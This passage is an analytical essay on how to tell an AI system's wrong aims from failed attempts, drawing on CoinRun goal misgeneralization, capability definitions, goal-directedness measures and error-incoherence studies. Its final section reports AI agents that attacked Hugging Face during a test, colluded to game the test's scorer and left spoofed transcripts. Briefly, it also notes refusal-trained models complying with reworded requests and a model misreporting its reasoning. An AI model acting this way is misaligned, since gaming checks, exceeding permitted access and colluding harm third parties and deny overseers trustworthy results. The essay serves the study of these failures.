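The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

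Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to be pursuing a different goal. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

But perhaps the agent wanted the coin and was bad at finding it. Its skill at dodging enemies doesn't rule this out, because it never had to look for a coin in training. Langosco and colleagues say that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". That agent sounds like the shopper who made a failed attempt because he didn't recognize the margarine.

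The best evidence against this explanation comes from inside the agent, which had an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. The researchers compared the critic's estimates with and without a coin in view, using 950 images from different stages of the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. If the agent had been aiming for coins and recognized them only in their usual place, a coin at the end of the level should have changed the estimates.

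This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the critic predicts reward and doesn't select actions. Someone who had found a prize at the end of every corridor would also expect one at the end of the next, and that expectation would be a false belief rather than a new desire.

In another test, the actor's behaviour didn't match the critic's estimates. The researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. This supports "move right" over "go to the wall" as a description of the actor's behaviour. But an agent looking for a coin beyond the wall might have done the same. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives could explain the agent's behaviour, and say it is enough for their purposes that a plausible one exists.

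A second game gives clearer evidence of a wrong aim. An agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes, with chests still unopened, it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it already had. Bad planning could explain why it collected useless keys, but going after the ones in the corner makes more sense as a failed attempt to get more keys than as a bad way of opening chests.

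In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. Networks like these can evidently learn to look for coins, but the retrained agents are different agents, so their success doesn't show what the original one was trying to do.

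### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for goal misgeneralization. It compares two explanations of a path τ that a system takes. On one, the system is an *agent* with some reward function R. On the other, it is a *device* d that responds to its surroundings by a fixed rule:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight that the researchers give each reward function or device in advance, and the sums are over all of them. A system counts as having misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward but its paths are more probable under the agent explanation.

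They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed themselves. In the table, a lower figure means the explanation makes the path more probable.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders mostly at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
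| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates a system that goes to the wrong place from one that is lost. But like the assumption of noisy rationality, it assumes that an agent's mistakes are all random, so someone who misreads a map and walks confidently to the wrong square would count as aiming at that square. Langosco and colleagues mention other limits, including that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

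### Would it succeed if it tried?

Researchers can tell a language model what they want, which they couldn't do with the CoinRun agent. But when a model fails, it may be unable to do what they asked, or it may not be trying. Models trained to refuse harmful requests, for example, often comply when someone rewords the request. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, therefore distinguish what a model can do from how well it performs. Roughly, they say a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed if it tried.

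Requiring that the model be trying to do the task also rules out coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer every question with 57, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but this is no evidence that it can add.

Harding and Sharadin say that a model tries to do something when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing it. This definition doesn't assume that the model has intentions. If "trying" meant having an aim, we would need to know a model's aims before we could measure its abilities. To test whether a model is trying to add 23 and 34, they suggest replacing 23 with 24, which should change its answer, and replacing "+" with "plus", which should not. The model that was told to output 57 would fail the first part because it would still answer 57.

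This test doesn't presuppose an aim in the model, but it does require someone to choose a task and decide which changes are relevant to it. It also has trouble with systematic errors. The child who forgets to carry answers 32 to 27 + 15. If we change one number at a time, her answer changes every time, and if we only reword the question, it stays the same. So she seems to be trying to add. But if we change both numbers and ask for 20 + 12, the correct answer falls from 42 to 32 and hers is still 32, so now she seems not to be. (Someone who adds perfectly has a similar problem, because 23 + 34 and 24 + 33 have the same sum, so the test needs some repair anyway.)

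Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to apply their definition, which refers to the best explanation. But "adding without carrying" predicts the child's answers better than "adding" does. To measure an ability, Harding and Sharadin would discard the outputs that aren't attempts and score the rest. If we conclude that the child isn't trying to add when a sum needs carrying, we would discard all her wrong answers and reach the odd result that she can add. They do warn against relying on a score when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but sums without carrying are not an especially narrow range.

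We can also consider what else the child does, but a model's evaluators may have only its answers. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour alone doesn't determine the best explanation and suggest that researchers may have to look inside the model. So we can define trying without assuming that a model has intentions, but we still need more than its answers to tell a failed attempt at one task from a success at another.

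### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, try to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal by testing how well a utility function, which plays the part of a reward function, predicts the system's policy. For each average score possible under the utility function, they find the most random policy that achieves it, which keeps unnecessary assumptions out of the prediction. The system's goal-directedness towards that utility function is the accuracy of whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does. This is meant to measure how unlikely it is that the system got its score by accident.

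Suppose the tubs look alike on a tenth of our shopper's trips, and he takes margarine on all of those and butter on the rest. With a utility function that rewards butter, the best we can predict is that he has a 90% chance of taking butter on any trip. With one that rewards butter when the tubs differ and margarine when they look alike, we can predict every purchase. So by this measure he is more goal-directed towards this strange goal than towards butter. The definition also includes low scores as well as high ones, so a man who always takes margarine is just as goal-directed towards butter as a man who always takes butter. The measure shows that his choices depend on which tub is butter, but not whether he wants butter.

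*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and argues that looking for goals inside a system is also problematic. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The shopper example doesn't support a conclusion that strong. How well a specified goal predicts a system's behaviour is an objective question. The difficulty is choosing between goals that predict the behaviour about equally well for different reasons.

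We can avoid that difficulty by giving the system a goal ourselves. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their tasks require gathering information, cognitive effort and carrying out a plan. They use subtasks to measure each model's capabilities, then check whether it does as well on the whole task as those capabilities would allow. They found that most models available by April 2025 that they tested were not fully goal-directed, though later models may differ.

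We could first ask the shopper to read some labels. If he gets 99 out of 100 right but still brings home margarine on every tenth trip, he can tell butter from margarine but isn't using that ability. He may be careless, or it may never have occurred to him to check. The shortfall would point to a different aim only if we could rule out those explanations too.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

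Another approach is to see whether a system fails in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, put the same questions to a model many times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance the model's *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all its mistakes are inconsistent.

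Two shoppers each take margarine on one trip in ten. The first takes it whenever the tubs look alike, and the second takes it at random. If we treat trips with lookalike tubs and trips without them as two questions, and measure errors by squared distance, the first shopper's error-incoherence is 0 and the second's is 0.9. The second figure is high partly because he makes so few mistakes, and it would fall to 0.5 if he took margarine at random on half his trips.

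Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models (o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems, and questions about how an AI system should behave. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On the science and software tasks, a model's longer attempts at the same question were also markedly less consistent than its shorter ones, though about as accurate.

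Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes, and on easy questions their remaining mistakes were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their mistakes tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, as expected, but a system that acts in the world often can't try again.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, they imitated it better, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that a network learns the correct objective faster than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps. On this interpretation, the larger networks' remaining errors are mostly failed attempts at the right aim.

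Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also measure the instability that Goldstein and Levinstein saw as the most serious objection to attributing goals to language models.

But they describe bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and the first shopper is a counterexample. He always wants butter, but he makes the same mistake every time because he can't tell the tubs apart. A model with a common misconception about physics might also give the same wrong answer in every sample without aiming at anything unusual. The researchers measure bias against a target they have chosen, and a model can miss that target consistently because of a wrong aim, a false belief or a faulty method.

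Inconsistent results don't imply that an aim is missing, either. A poor darts player may hit a different part of the board with every throw while aiming at the bullseye each time. If her throws average out at the bullseye, that is some evidence that she was aiming at it.

A better sign of an aim is that a system keeps getting the same result by different means. A man who wants margarine will go to another shop if the first has sold out, and he will still choose margarine if the labels have larger letters. A man who wants butter but confuses the tubs will switch to butter once he can read the label. So researchers learn more by changing the information and obstacles a system faces than by repeating the same question. This test is close to Blackburn's appeal to what people would do after investigation, and it has similar limits, since some mistakes are stubborn enough to persist even when the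 labels are easier to read.

### A judgement about motive

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' computer-security skills. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation that included a judgement about why the agents did it.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's reconstruction was that the agents' primary motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. One of the investigators gives a similar account in a summary. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept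 their cheats.

According to the opening of the report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. They had records of the agents' actions, written reasoning and messages to one another. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, too many for three people to read carefully in six days. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the investigators couldn't assume every record was genuine.

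Their judgement is an interpretation of the kind that Davidson and Dennett described. If the agents had only wanted the answers, days of work on the scorer would be hard to explain. What the agents wrote is weaker evidence on its own, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be false, as when Claude claimed to have carried the 1. But messages that lead other agents to work on the scorer are also part of the agents' behaviour, so an explanation of the attack has to account for them.

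Several hundred agents working on one problem for days don't look much like an incoherent "hot mess", but this doesn't necessarily conflict with Hägele and colleagues' findings. They believed the targets in their own tasks were well specified, and worried that consistent errors would come to dominate where training rewards something other than what its designers intended. They thought their results made research on this danger more important.

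METR's judgement also doesn't settle what the agents ultimately wanted. Understanding the scorer was presumably a means to something else, such as a high score. The agents might have wanted the score whatever OpenAI thought of their methods, which would be a wrong aim. Or they might have been trying to do what OpenAI had asked and badly misjudged what it would accept, which would be a failed attempt. If they had been told that OpenAI would disregard any result they got this way, agents trying to do what it had asked should have stopped, while agents that cared only about the score would have had a reason to keep going as long as the scorer still gave them points.
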